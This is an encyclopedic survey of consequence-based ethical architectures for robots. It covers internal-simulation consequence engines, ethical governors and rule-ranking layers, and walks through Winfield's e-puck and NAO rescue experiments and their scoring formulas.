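# Consequence-based ethical architectures for robots and autonomous agents

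## What a consequence-based ethical robot is

A consequence-based ethical robot predicts the outcome of each action it could take, judges those outcomes against values its designers supplied, and acts on that judgment. Research on such robots belongs to machine ethics, a field between computer science and moral philosophy that works on machines that can take moral considerations into account. The field is small. In *How to make an ethical robot, and why we probably shouldn't*, the Bristol roboticist Alan Winfield (2025) wrote that no ethical robots were yet in real-world use.

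*Towards an Ethical Robot* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2014) describes a robot that detects a person walking towards a hole in the ground and must choose between four moves. If it stands still or goes ahead and left, it stays safe but the person falls in. If it goes straight ahead, both fall in. If it goes ahead and right, it enters the person's path, and the two may collide at low speed before she reaches the hole. A robot that also predicts what will happen to the person, and ranks her safety above its own, goes right, whereas one that protected only itself would choose one of the two moves that keep it safe.

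To get there it runs a loop, which the other designs in this family share with variations:

1. It lists its candidate actions, the options it will compare before acting.
2. It predicts the outcome of each, for itself and for anyone nearby.
3. It values the predicted outcomes, often with a number for how good or bad each one is (a utility).
4. It compares those values and chooses.
5. It acts, and starts again with fresh sensor data.

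Winfield and colleagues' robot repeated this loop about twice a second. It predicted outcomes with an internal model, a simulation of itself, the other agents and their surroundings. A consequence engine is the part of the system that runs such a simulation for each candidate action and evaluates the results. Some later systems predict with a causal or learned model instead, but the rest of the loop is much the same.

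### Consequences, rules and intentions

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* defines consequentialism about acts as the view that whether an act is right depends only on the consequences of that act or of something related to it, such as a general rule requiring acts of the same kind. Utilitarianism is the best-known version, and its classic form adds up the pleasure and pain of everyone affected. A robot can be consequentialist without making this calculation, because consequentialism leaves open which outcomes are valuable. Consequentialists may recognise several values, and may rank them so that no amount of a lower one outweighs a higher one, as in a robot that puts human safety before obedience and obedience before its own survival.

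Classic utilitarians judged an act by its actual consequences, whatever the agent had foreseen, but a robot must choose its actions using predicted consequences. If it blocks a walker who would have stopped at the edge anyway, the result may be worse than if the robot had stood still, even though its procedure worked as designed.

Deontological theories judge choices by something other than their outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) says that, on the most familiar accounts, some choices are forbidden however good their effects. A rule against ever running into a person would forbid the only rescue available to the robot. Other deontologists look at intentions. Under the doctrine of double effect, nobody may intend an evil, even as a means to something better, but an evil that is only foreseen may sometimes be justifiable. That test is awkward to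 apply to a machine. It requires someone to attribute mental states to the machine correctly, as Bremner, Dennis and colleagues point out in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*.

Many deontologists also distinguish causing harm from failing to prevent it. The categorical prohibition on killing covers holding a baby's head under water, but not leaving a baby face down in a puddle, which is a failure to save it. The loop has no such distinction unless its designers add one. Standing still is another candidate action scored by its predicted outcome, so it scores as badly as the fall that follows.

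In practice the robots mix rules and consequences, since they use fixed rules to rank outcomes. In Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot?* (2015), Winfield reported that the philosopher Rebecca Reilly-Cooper accepted that the robot was ethical in a limited sense. She reasoned that any plausible moral theory pays some attention to consequences, so the robot attends to one kind of moral consideration, even if nobody can claim that it picks the right action all things considered. Systems that learn from rewards also tend to be consequence-based. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) notes that a designer who instils ethical behaviour by assigning numbers to outcomes has more or less adopted a consequentialist account.

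### What kind of moral agent the robot is

The philosopher James Moor, in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009), classified machines by how ethics enters into their operation. An ethical impact agent is anything whose actions have good or bad effects, even a digital watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations built into its design. For example, a cash machine pays out the right amount, and an aircraft's warning system alerts the pilot when the ground is near, because engineers did the moral thinking beforehand. An explicit ethical agent processes ethical information itself in a variety of situations and can reasonably resolve conflicts between principles. Full ethical agents, of which normal adult humans are the prime example, also have consciousness, intentionality and free will.

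On this scale, a robot that halts whenever someone steps in front of it is implicit. Winfield classed the robot at the hole as explicit because it models the consequences of its options and applies ethical rules to choose among them. He also called it an "ethical zombie" because the harm-minimising rules in its code compel its decisions and it cannot justify them afterwards. Classing it as explicit looks a little generous, since Moor asked for sensitive judgement across many situations, and a machine with one hazard and one rule has very little of that. Dennis and Fisher (2018), in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, read Moor as requiring explicit agents to be able to justify their choices, an ability that Winfield reserves for full agents. Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020), in *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, object that Moor never defines a moral agent,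 and that it is debatable whether an autopilot is an agent of any kind.

None of the designs depends on settling this or requires the robot to be a full moral agent. Bremner and colleagues disclaim the idea outright and ask only that the robot's reasoning take ethical considerations into account. Moor considers full agents too high an aim for the time being and implicit agents too low. He defends the aim between them by analogy with chess. A chess program plays well without consciousness because it receives adequate information about the game and processes it well, and he sees no reason why limited ethical decisions should need more.

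### The controller and its ethical layer

Most robot controllers fit a three-level scheme. *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2017) illustrates it with a delivery robot. The top level sets a long-term goal, such as delivering a package to room 221. The middle level breaks the goal into tasks like following the corridor and opening the door. The bottom level turns each task into motor actions, such as raising the arm and turning the wrist joint.

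An ethical layer is a fourth part that evaluates candidate actions before the robot carries them out. Designers do not have to keep it separate, and Vanderelst and Winfield concede that human brains probably use the same machinery for ethical decisions as for any others. They separate the layer for engineering reasons. A last check just before execution can act as a fail-safe, and people can examine and verify the layer without analysing the whole controller. In the 2014 robot, the consequence engine ran alongside the controller, which could work normally without it.

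Designers disagree about which level the layer should supervise. Vanderelst and Winfield let it evaluate all three levels by working out which motor actions a goal or task would lead to and simulating them. Bremner and colleagues place it between tasks and motor actions, where it receives the tasks that the controller suggests and passes down the most ethically appropriate one for execution. The level determines what counts as a candidate action. Walking to the table has a predictable effect on a bystander, but a single turn of a joint usually does not.

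### From veto to intervention

The ethical layer is modeled on the ethical governor, which Ronald Arkin and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology designed for autonomous weapons. Dennis and Fisher report that researchers generally credit it as the first implementation of ethical machine reasoning. Arkin named it after the governor on James Watt's steam engine, a device that keeps the engine within safe bounds.

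The governor sat between a simulated drone's controller and its weapons. When the controller proposed lethal force, the governor turned the available data into logical statements, for example that the target was inside the permitted zone or that a cultural landmark was nearby. It tested those statements against prohibitions and obligations that Arkin's team had drawn from the laws of war and the rules of engagement. The governor blocked the attack if it violated any prohibition or if no obligation required it. In one simulated trial, the drone found enemy soldiers gathered in a cemetery and the controller proposed a strike, which the governor suppressed because cemeteries counted as protected cultural property. If a proposal passed the rules, the governor searched for a combination of weapon and release position that would keep collateral damage acceptable. Arkin's team assumed that the drone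 could identify its targets accurately, and acknowledged that this was a major assumption.

So the governor did predict consequences, but only within limits set by rules and only for an attack the controller had already proposed. It could change the details of the strike, block it or request a new plan, but it could not come up with a different course of action itself.

Engineers still build layers of this type. *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control* (Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut, 2026) presents one for robot arms, in which a small language model reads a written description of the task and the governor computes a risk score. If the score is below a threshold, the arm proceeds; otherwise it moves to a safe pose. The classifier was right about 72–73% of the time on everyday moral examples in text, and it missed roughly a third of the ones it should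 have flagged. The arm trials used simulated tasks. Even with a perfect classifier, the governor could not help someone walking towards a hole, because its only response to risk is to move the arm to a safe pose.

A governor that can only veto proposals cannot make the robot rescue anyone. Suppose a person is about to fall, and the robot's controller proposes a route to its own destination that goes nowhere near them. The proposal injures nobody, so the governor has no ground for blocking it, and the person falls. If the governor blocks it anyway, the robot stands still and the person still falls. The first law of robotics in Isaac Asimov's science fiction forbids a robot to hurt anyone or, "through inaction, allow a human being to come to harm". To satisfy the second clause, the robot must have a rescue among its candidate actions, so something has to generate one.

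Researchers have tried several ways of ensuring that the options the layer evaluates include a rescue. In the 2014 robot, the controller offered a grid of points to which the robot could move, so some of them were certain to be interceptions. Bremner and colleagues object that this works only where the space of options is small and tidy, and that rewriting the controller to suggest everything loses the benefit of a layer that engineers can test separately. Vanderelst and Winfield's later version compared only a handful of options. Dennis and Fisher pointed out that if the controller's few suggestions happened to include the rescue, ethical considerations must already have shaped the controller. Bremner and colleagues therefore gave the layer its own planner. When every task from the controller would leave the person too close to danger, the planner generates new tasks, such as walking to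 a point on the person's path, and the layer evaluates those as well. The planner relies on a hand-written shortcut that suits their one scenario, and they admit that it does not generalise well.

Giving a robot the power to intervene, rather than only a veto, raises the worry that it will interfere too much. Moor observed that Asimov's first law, applied thoroughly, might oblige robots to roam the world preventing harm, or lead a robotic assistant to interfere with any plan that carried some risk. Dennis and Fisher give the example of a home-support robot, which might properly check that its owner knows the dangers of smoking but should then let the owner smoke. An ethical layer that valued only physical safety would wrongly interfere, however accurate its predictions.

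### Making the reasoning open to inspection

Some designers write the ethical layer as a BDI agent, a program that chooses actions by applying explicit rules to its beliefs (information about the world, which may be wrong), desires (long-term goals) and intentions (goals it is actively pursuing). On each cycle, the program updates its beliefs, finds a rule whose conditions hold and carries it out. In Bremner and colleagues' robot, for example, the belief that the person is close to danger activates a rule that breaks ties by choosing the shortest walk. An engineer can later trace a decision to the rule and beliefs behind it, which is hard with only a numerical score and close to impossible with a neural network.

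Model checking automatically searches every possible run of a model to see whether a stated property always holds. For an ethical layer, the checker gives the agent every combination of outside information it could receive and looks for a run that breaks the property, such as one in which the agent picks a dangerous task when a safer one was available. If the checker finds no such run, the agent's choices satisfy the property given what it believes, but a bad sensor reading or a wrong forecast can still lead to harm.

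### Where the designs differ

The architectures differ at almost every step of the loop. They forecast in different ways, and the method limits which values they can protect. Dennis and Fisher point out that simulation is well suited to predicting collisions and falls but poorly suited to estimating risks to privacy or free will. The architectures also differ in where the candidate actions come from and in whether they forecast a single outcome or several possible outcomes with probabilities. Some combine all concerns into one score, as the early Bristol engines did with a weighted sum, while others keep the concerns separate and apply them in order of priority.

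The values may come from the programmer, a published ethical code, or the judgements of professional ethicists. GenEth, a system by Michael and Susan Anderson, uses machine learning to turn ethicists' judgements into a general principle. Designers must also decide whether the values stay fixed or change with the situation. Time is a further constraint, since a robot preventing an accident has a fraction of a second to act, while a program advising a committee has minutes. The need for proof also constrains the design, because a system that reasons with arbitrary numbers is harder to model-check than one that reasons with a few logical conditions.

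Designers also choose how much behaviour to judge at once, and most have chosen single actions or short plans. *Mechanical Conscience* (2026), which traces its proposal back to governors and consequence engines, criticises both for this. Its alternative keeps a running total of how far the machine's behaviour has strayed from what is acceptable over its whole course, so that small deviations add up.

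## Predicting outcomes by internal simulation

Winfield and colleagues built the robot at the hole from an e-puck, a small wheeled research robot, and ran its internal model in an off-the-shelf simulator called Stage. On each cycle, the system went through these steps:

1. A tracking system supplied the position and heading of every robot in the arena, and the internal model started from those values.
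2. For each candidate action, such as driving to a particular point, the consequence engine simulated the next ten seconds, moving the other agents as well as the robot itself.
3. An evaluator checked the simulated paths for harm and scored the danger to each agent.
4. A separate safety and ethics module applied its rule to the scores, and the engine sent the results to the robot's controller, which selected the next action.

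The engine kept none of its predictions from one cycle to the next.

### Scoring the hole example

Winfield and colleagues illustrated the scoring with danger values from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal). They gave a low-speed collision a 4, since it is unsafe but probably not serious.

| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to person | Predicted outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | Robot safe, person falls in |
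| Ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall in |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | Robot and person collide |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | Robot safe, person falls in |

Under their rule, if the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot picks from the actions that are safe for itself. Otherwise it picks the action that is least dangerous for the person. Here her danger scores differ (10, 10, 4 and 10), so the robot picks the action with the lowest score and moves ahead and to the right, into the collision.

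Actions count as "equally safe" for her even if they all leave her in equal danger. If the robot were too far away to help, her score would be 10 in every row, so the first branch would apply and the robot would protect itself. The second branch doesn't use the robot's own score. The robot would take an action that scored 10 for itself to lower her score from 1 to 0, and if two actions were equally good for her, the rule as written would output both, even if one of them wrecked the robot.

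Choosing the lowest sum of the two columns would also select the collision, which totals 8, against 10, 20 and 10 for the alternatives. But that agreement depends on the number chosen for a collision. If each 4 were a 6, the collision would total 12, and a robot that minimised the total would let her fall, while the two-branch rule would still send it to intercept her.

### What the robots actually ran

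The e-pucks chose from a grid of about 30 destinations around the hole and the goal, instead of running the two-branch rule. That was too many destinations to score by hand, so Winfield and colleagues calculated the scores with potential functions, which give every point on the floor a value. The robot chose destinations with better values. One function favoured destinations closer to the robot's goal. A second, stronger function applied only when the simulation showed another robot in danger, and it favoured destinations that brought the rescuer closer to that robot.

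Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, who rebuilt the engine in a form suited to model checking, describe the original score as a weighted sum of four terms:

- how close the action would take the robot to its goal
- whether the action would put the robot in danger
- whether a proxy human (a robot playing the part of a person) would be in danger
- how close the action would take the robot to the proxy humans

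The robot took the action with the highest total. The designers chose the weights so that a bad outcome for a proxy human would rule out an action however well it scored on the other terms. A weighted sum can therefore behave like a rule that puts human safety first, but only if the weights are large enough, and someone has to check that they are for every situation the robot might meet.

Comparing predicted outcomes was only part of what led to the rescue. Once the simulation detected the danger, the second potential function, a hand-written pull towards the endangered robot, helped produce the response. Winfield and colleagues say this pull was not strictly necessary but made the robot react significantly faster.

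### Rescuing one proxy human, and two

Winfield and colleagues tested the robot in an arena of 2.2 by 1.8 metres. The hole, a square with 60 cm sides, existed only in the rescuer's data. The proxy humans were e-pucks that drove straight ahead and turned away from obstacles that their infra-red sensors detected. They had no information about the hole, so they headed straight for it.

In the first trial, the rescuer was alone and the direct route to its goal crossed the hole. It steered around the hole every time. In the second trial, a proxy human set off towards the hole, and the rescuer left its route, cut across the other robot's path and then went on to its goal. It saved the proxy human in every run, although Winfield and colleagues do not state the number of runs. The rescue worked because the proxy human's avoidance reflex turned it away from the approaching rescuer, but a person might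 step around the rescuer and carry on towards the hole.

The third trial added a second proxy human. Both started at the same distance from the hole, and the rescuer had no rule for choosing between them. In 33 runs, it saved one of them 16 times, both 3 times and neither 14 times, according to Winfield's Robohub article *Experiments designing an ethical robot* (2014). It therefore saved at least one in about 58% of runs.

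Winfield reported that in the 14 failures the robot clearly had time to save one proxy human, but that the videos showed it starting towards one, turning towards the other and losing the time it needed to reach either. In one such run, the engine had detected danger to both by 5.7 seconds, the robot had still not selected which one to help at 7.6 seconds, and by 10.5 seconds it was too late to save either.

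The robot switched between the two rescues because they scored almost the same, so a tiny change in position could reverse their order, and because the engine kept no record of its choice half a second earlier. The successes were largely luck. The robots never started in exactly the same places or at exactly the same moment, so in some runs the engine detected one danger first and the rescuer was on its way before the other appeared. When the first rescue went quickly, there was sometimes time for a second. Winfield (2018), in *Experiments in Artificial Theory of Mind*, reported the same switching in later trials with humanoid robots and called the robot "pathologically indecisive".

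The team left out a tie-breaking rule because they thought ethicists should decide whom a robot saves first. In the slides *Ethics for Autonomous Robots*, Winfield, Blum and Liu (2015) traced the robot's dithering to its lack of memory, but judged that remembering the first decision and sticking to it would be "just as bad". That seems too harsh for this experiment, where sticking to the first choice would probably have saved someone in most of the 14 failed runs. But it would be a poor policy if the first person stopped of her own accord while the second kept walking.

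Control engineers limit this kind of switching by requiring the alternative to be better by a set margin. *LLA-MPPI* (Jung, AL-Sunni and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller for a four-legged robot that uses whichever physics model best explains the robot's recent movements, but replaces the current model only if a rival's recent prediction error is lower by such a margin. This stops noise from causing needless switches. A rescue robot with a similar margin would stay on course unless the other person's danger became clearly more urgent. It would no longer lose both people by hesitating between them, though the ethical question of who should come first would remain open.

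### The corridor experiment

The rescue trials had few moving agents and no comparison with a robot that lacked the engine. In *Simulation-Based Internal Models for Safer Robots*, Blum, Winfield and Hafner (2018) used more agents and included that comparison, though they tested the robot's own safety rather than rescue. An e-puck had to travel two metres along a corridor one metre wide while five others moved about in it at random speeds, bouncing off the walls and each other. The team counted the robot as unsafe whenever another came within 22 cm.

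In the comparison condition, the same robot drove straight for the far end and used only its infra-red sensors to avoid collisions. Each pair of runs began from the same starting positions, and the team randomly varied which of the six robots played each role. They ran 54 repeats with real robots and 88 in simulation.

The engine scored options more coarsely than in the rescue trials. Destinations nearer the far end of the corridor had higher base values. If the simulation showed another robot coming too close, the engine subtracted 100 times the largest base value, which in effect ruled that destination out. The penalty was the same however close the other robot would come, so if every option was unsafe, the robot would take whichever was best for its task.

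The results with real robots were as follows:

| Average per run | Infra-red avoidance only | With consequence engine |
|---|---|---|
| Share of time unsafe | 25.2% | 2.0% |
| Time to reach the end | 19.6 s | 31.6 s |
| Distance travelled | 1.93 m | 2.65 m |
| Simulations per update | 0 | 9.1 |

The engine cut unsafe time by more than 90%, but the robot took about 60% longer to arrive. When the team ran the whole experiment in simulation, unsafe time fell further, from 22.3% to 0.3%, because the internal model and the world it was predicting were the same program. In his summary for Robohub's *Simulation-based internal models for safer robots* (2018), Winfield writes that unsafe time fell to zero, which is nearly true of the simulated runs but not of the physical ones.

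The comparison is somewhat biased in favour of prediction. The infra-red sensors had a range of a few centimetres, so the reactive robot could not detect others until they were well inside the 22 cm limit. The robot with the engine had precise tracking data for all its neighbours as well as the ability to look ahead, and the experiment cannot separate the effects of these two advantages. Giving the reactive robot the same tracking data would have made the comparison fairer.

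### How well can a robot predict people?

The engine in the corridor also benefited from an internal model that ran exactly the same control code as the robots it was predicting, an advantage no robot has with people. This let it forecast how the other robots would bounce off walls and turn away from each other. Its other assumptions were simple. Winfield calls the model "ballistic", meaning that in it, others keep their current speed and direction unless they meet an obstacle. Blum and colleagues compare the proxies to pedestrians absorbed in their phones, whom a robot can avoid without their noticing it.

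The assumption that other agents move ballistically fails when they are also predicting. Winfield had two robots approach each other, each with its own consequence engine and each treating the other as ballistic. In four of five runs they passed without trouble. In the fifth, both turned into each other's path at the same moment and dodged back and forth, as pedestrians sometimes do, before getting past.

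Predictions of how real people will move have large errors. In *How Human Motion Prediction Quality Shapes Social Robot Navigation Performance*, Stratton, Singamaneni and colleagues (2026) had 80 participants, two at a time, build towers of blocks while a robot moved among them in a square with sides of 3.5 metres. The robot used five methods of dealing with people, ranging from ignoring them to predicting their movements with a learned neural model. Of the four methods that made predictions, the most accurate on average simply assumed that people keep their current velocity. Its predictions over the next 4.8 seconds were off by an average of 1.15 metres at the American site and 0.93 metres at the French one. With errors that large, a robot could mistake someone who will walk into a hole for someone who will pass beside it.

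Better models should narrow this gap. In *Model Predictive Control for Crowd Navigation via Learning-Based Trajectory Prediction*, Aslam, Derajic and colleagues (2025) cut prediction errors by up to 76% in uncrowded settings with a learned predictor. But better models cannot close the gap completely, because people move differently even when they walk the same route for the same purpose. *Comparing Utility of Inertial, Occupancy, Semantic, and Intent Information in Human Motion* (2026) measured this variation in eight walkers, who strayed from their average path by 0.17 metres, and by more when turning or speeding up.

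In Stratton and colleagues' study, a lower average error did not make the robot more useful either. Team productivity was, if anything, slightly lower when predictions were more accurate. They explain that two forecasts with the same average error can have very different effects. For example, a forecast that underestimates a person's speed can make the robot pull out in front of her because it appears to have time to cross. An ethical layer needs forecasts that predict harmful events correctly, and average error is a poor measure of that.

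Their other main finding was that people did much less to avoid the robot than the robot did to avoid them. At the American site, where the robot was small and light, people on average did not give way to it at all, and often reached around it to place their blocks. This bears directly on rescue by interception. The e-puck rescuer saved its proxy human every time because the proxy was programmed to turn away. The participants were busy with a task and in no danger, so their behavior may not be a good guide to how someone would react to a robot cutting across her path, but a designer cannot assume that she would turn away.

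### How far ahead to look

A robot must predict far enough ahead to have time to act. The e-puck rescuer could travel at most one metre in its ten-second look-ahead, so it could not save anyone farther away unless the danger was visible earlier. But prediction errors grow with time, and a person walking at an ordinary pace covers more than ten metres in ten seconds and may turn or stop at any point.

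Looking too far ahead causes a different problem. Blum and colleagues note that, given enough time, almost every course of action leads to some dangerous encounter, so a robot that ruled out every action with danger anywhere in its future would be unable to act. They suggest giving distant dangers less weight, but in the experiment they instead adjusted the look-ahead separately for each action, between 7.5 and 15 seconds. If an action seemed safe, the engine looked 50% further ahead on the next update. If it seemed dangerous, the engine shortened the look-ahead by 20% and simulated the action again at once. A danger eleven seconds away would then be ignored for the moment, but one five seconds away would still count against the action. *Optimal-Horizon Social Robot Navigation in Heterogeneous Crowds* (2026) extends the idea by training a robot to adjust its look-ahead to the density of the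 crowd.

Roboticists know a related failure as the freezing robot problem. *TASC* (2026) describes how a planner that does not model how people make room for a robot will treat every path through a dense crowd as unsafe, so the robot stops or makes needless manoeuvres. Robots can also stall when a safe path exists. The planner in *MPPI Planning with Gaussian-Based Human Cost Function for Social Navigation* (2026) had no collisions in 300 simulated trials, but the share of trials that timed out rose from 7% to 59% as the crowd grew denser, because its scoring favoured waiting for people to clear. Such delays matter more for a rescue robot than for a delivery robot, because they can let somebody fall.

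### Sensing and computing power

In both Bristol experiments, the robot got everyone's position from a motion-capture system, which used cameras around the arena to track reflective markers on the robots. The designers had programmed the arena's layout into the simulation, so the rescuer could not have responded to a new hazard. When Blum and colleagues compared simulated paths with real ones, they attributed most of the error in longer predictions to the tracking system, whose coordinates were rotated by about three degrees, rather than to the simulator.

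A robot that relies on its own camera has a harder task. *EgoTraj-Bench* (2025), a set of recordings for testing prediction from a moving observer's viewpoint, includes cases where people disappear behind others or leave the field of view, trackers confuse one person with another, and the observer's estimate of its own motion drifts. Any of these would give the internal model a false starting point, and the error would affect every outcome simulated from it. Many recent experiments still avoid the problem. Stratton and colleagues used motion capture, and *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (2026) tracked people with a camera fixed in the room.

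Computing power was the tightest limit on simulation in 2014, and that limit has since eased the most. The Stage simulator ran about 600 times faster than real time on a laptop, so it could simulate 300 seconds of events in each half-second update, enough to test 30 actions for ten seconds each. Blum and colleagues reduced the computation needed by simulating only the destinations and robots within a certain area around the robot, smaller behind it than in front. By 2026, Stratton and colleagues' robots compared 2,000 possible trajectories up to 50 times a second on a graphics processor. Jung and colleagues tested up to 10,000 physics models in parallel, each for a single time step, while their controller replanned about every 18 milliseconds.

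The number of action sequences to simulate grows exponentially with the number of successive choices, even if faster hardware shortens each simulation. The Bristol engines simulated the robot continuing each candidate action throughout. If the robot could choose among 30 actions at three successive moments, there would be 27,000 sequences to simulate, and a fourth moment would raise the total to 810,000. Blum and colleagues did not solve this problem and expected it to prevent their method from scaling to robots with more complex behaviour.

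Much of the recent speed also comes from assuming that people move at a constant velocity. Because this forecast doesn't depend on what the robot does, the planner can calculate it once and test thousands of trajectories against it. This is enough for avoiding a person but not for rescuing one. A rescue succeeds only if the robot's action changes where the person goes, so the engine has to predict the person's response to each candidate action separately.

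## Turning predicted outcomes into a choice

Once a robot has predicted the outcome of each candidate action, it needs a rule for ranking those outcomes. Two teams tried different rules on the same kind of robot in almost the same setting. Vanderelst and Winfield reduced each predicted outcome to a single number and had the robot choose the action with the highest number. Bremner and colleagues kept the measures separate and ranked them in strict priority order, so that a lower-priority measure counts only when the options tie on every higher one.

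Both teams used Asimov's three laws as the robot's ethical code. The first law concerns harm to people. The second requires a robot to obey people unless that would break the first, and the third requires it to protect itself unless that would break either of the others. The laws are a convenient test because they are short and already ranked, but neither team recommends them for real robots.

### One number for each action

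The robots were NAOs, humanoids about 60 cm tall. One had the ethical layer, and the other was the proxy human. The arena contained two small tables, one of which the experimenters designated as dangerous. For each destination the robot could choose, the internal model predicted how far from the dangerous table each of the two would end up. It turned that distance, d metres, into a safety value between 0 and 1:

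safety = 1 / (1 + e^(−10 × (d − 0.25)))

This is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve. The 0.25 is its midpoint, the distance at which safety equals 0.5, and the 10 sets how steeply it rises. Safety is 0.08 at the table, 0.92 half a metre away and almost 1 at a metre, so extra distance soon adds little safety. Vanderelst and Winfield chose both numbers arbitrarily and report that other values gave similar results.

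A second term records obedience. It is 1 if the action carries out an order from the proxy, −1 if it disregards one, and 0 if there is no order. The desirability of an action is then:

- robot's safety + 0.75 × obedience, if the proxy's safety is above 0.75
- the proxy's safety alone, if that is 0.75 or lower

The proxy's safety passes 0.75 when the proxy is 36 cm from the table, so the robot's own safety and its orders count only for actions that keep the proxy farther away than that. The formula gives the priorities Vanderelst and Winfield describe only if the 0.75 multiplies the obedience term. If it were subtracted instead, a rescue that disobeyed an order could never score above −0.75, and the robot would always let the proxy walk into danger.

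The ethical layer repeats this calculation about once a second. It enforces the best action only if that action beats the next best by at least 0.2. This margin is meant to stop small errors from making the robot switch back and forth, as the e-puck rescuer did.

### A rescue in numbers

Suppose table A is dangerous and the proxy is walking towards it. The distances are illustrative, and the last two columns give the formula's results for them.

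| Robot's destination | Proxy's final distance from A | Robot's final distance from A | Desirability, no order | Desirability, ordered to table B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table B | 0 m | 2 m | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| A point on the proxy's path | 1.5 m | 1 m | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| Table A | 0.5 m | 0 m | 0.08 | −0.67 |

Without an order, blocking the path scores highest by a wide margin. With an order to go to B, it still scores highest, but disobedience lowers its score by 0.75 and reduces its lead over B to 0.17, below the required 0.2. No safer position for the robot would increase that lead. Taken literally, the published rule would therefore not trigger a rescue against an order, although the robot carried one out in the experiments.

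The software probably applied the margin differently. *An architecture for ethical robots* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2016), an earlier version of the work, measured the gap between the best and worst options, which is 0.92 in the last column. That also makes more sense, because if two interception points were equally good, neither would beat the next best option.

The last row of the table shows another weakness. If the robot could save the proxy only by standing at the dangerous table itself, a robot without orders would be indifferent between letting the proxy reach the danger and taking its place. A robot ordered to B would let the proxy reach the danger. A disobedient rescue can never score above 0.25, so a robot under orders would obey whenever it predicted that the proxy would stop more than 14 cm from the danger, even between 14 and 36 cm, where the formula treats the proxy as unsafe.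 Vanderelst and Winfield correctly say that the formula allows disobedience where obeying would be catastrophic for the human, but Asimov's first law requires more.

The 2016 formula did not have this problem because it contained no obedience term. If the proxy was in danger or had given an order, the layer scored options only on the proxy's safety, so a rescue against an order led by about 0.92. If the proxy was safe, every option scored about the same and the layer left the robot to carry out the order. The later formula adds an obedience term, but because it combines everything into one number, that term also weakens the priority of rescue. Small changes to the curve matter too. Moving its midpoint from 0.25 to 0.5 metres would raise the 0.17 lead to about 0.24, enough to clear the margin.

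### Four experiments with the single score

The arena measured 3 by 2.5 metres and had a motion-capture system, as in the e-puck trials. The proxy walked in a straight line at about 3 cm per second. The experimenters let the robot move faster, at up to 8 cm per second, so that it could intercept the proxy from more places. The proxy turned its head towards its destination, and the robot used the direction of the proxy's gaze to infer which table it was heading for.

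The robot compared up to five destinations: the two tables and three points on the proxy's predicted path, leaving out any it could not reach before the proxy did. Vanderelst and Winfield thought a short list would be enough, partly because a model of human decision-making had fitted best when it assumed that people weigh only two or three alternatives at once.

They ran four experiments, apparently with five trials of each, using the same code throughout.

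| Experiment | Situation | What the robot did |
|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation | Robot starts towards the dangerous table, proxy stands still, no order | Went to the safe table |
| Obedience | As above, but the proxy orders the robot to the dangerous table | Went to the dangerous table |
| Human safety | Proxy walks to the dangerous table, robot starts towards the safe one | Stopped the proxy, then went to the safe table |
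| Safety against an order | As above, but the proxy has ordered the robot to the safe table | Stopped the proxy, then carried out the order |

The proxy gave its orders aloud, and the robot recognised them with speech software. While protecting the proxy in the third experiment, the robot came closer to the danger than the proxy did, as the ranking of the laws requires. The 2016 version adds a control for the fourth experiment. When the proxy's table was safe and the robot's was dangerous, the robot went straight to where it was told to go, so the proxy's movement alone did not make it delay an order.

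These results show that the robot could follow the laws in four situations chosen to tell the laws apart. They are weaker evidence about rescue, because both robots stopped automatically within half a metre of each other. The robot could therefore always stop the other by standing in its way, and this assumption was built into its internal model. The conflict in the fourth experiment was also mild, since the robot only had to delay carrying out the order.

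### Ranking the concerns instead

Bremner and colleagues rebuilt these experiments with a different decision rule. Their ethical layer compares tasks, which here are places to walk to, on one concern at a time:

1. how far the proxy would end up from danger
2. if the proxy has given an order, how close the robot would get to the place it was told to go
3. how far the robot would end up from danger
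4. a practical tie-breaker

The tie-breaker depends on how close the proxy is to danger. When the proxy is far away, the robot prefers the interception point where it would wait longest, because arriving early leaves room for errors in the forecast. When the proxy is close, the robot prefers the shortest walk, because NAOs sometimes fall over.

Each of the first three concerns has a threshold for "good enough". For example, the robot should stay at least 1.5 metres from danger and get within 0.5 metres of the ordered place. If two tasks both meet the threshold, they tie and the comparison moves to the next concern. If only one meets it, that task wins. If neither does, the task that does better on that concern wins, however small the difference. The danger threshold includes an extra half metre to allow for prediction errors, since the experimenters counted a robot as having encountered danger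 at one metre.

Suppose again that A is dangerous and the proxy is walking towards it, but that it has also ordered the robot to A. The robot compares three tasks, with illustrative distances:

| Task | Proxy's distance from A | Robot's distance from A |
|---|---|---|
| Go to A, as ordered | 1.0 m | 0.5 m |
| Block the path early | 2.1 m | 1.6 m |
| Block the path later | 1.7 m | 1.2 m |

Going to A fails on the first concern because it leaves the proxy less than 1.5 metres from danger. The other two tasks both meet that threshold, so they tie, even though blocking the path early would keep the proxy 40 cm farther from danger. The second concern is obeying the order to go to A. Neither remaining task brings the robot within 0.5 metres of A, so the robot chooses the one that brings it closer, which is blocking the path later. It never compares the tasks on the third concern, its own safety.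 Without the order, the second concern would not apply, and the third would favour blocking early, which keeps the robot more than 1.5 metres from danger.

Given the same distances, Vanderelst and Winfield's formula would send the robot to A. It would treat the proxy as safe in all three cases, so the order would determine the choice. The two robots choose differently here because their thresholds for danger to the human differ (36 cm and 1.5 metres), not because one uses a score and the other a ranking.

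### Inventing a rescue and recording the decision

The robot's controller proposes only the two tables as destinations. In the example, going to either would leave the proxy too close to danger, so the decision module adds a belief that new tasks are needed. That belief activates a rule that calls the layer's own planner, which finds the earliest point on the proxy's path that the robot can reach in time and adds two equally spaced points farther along. The layer then compares these three points with the original tasks.

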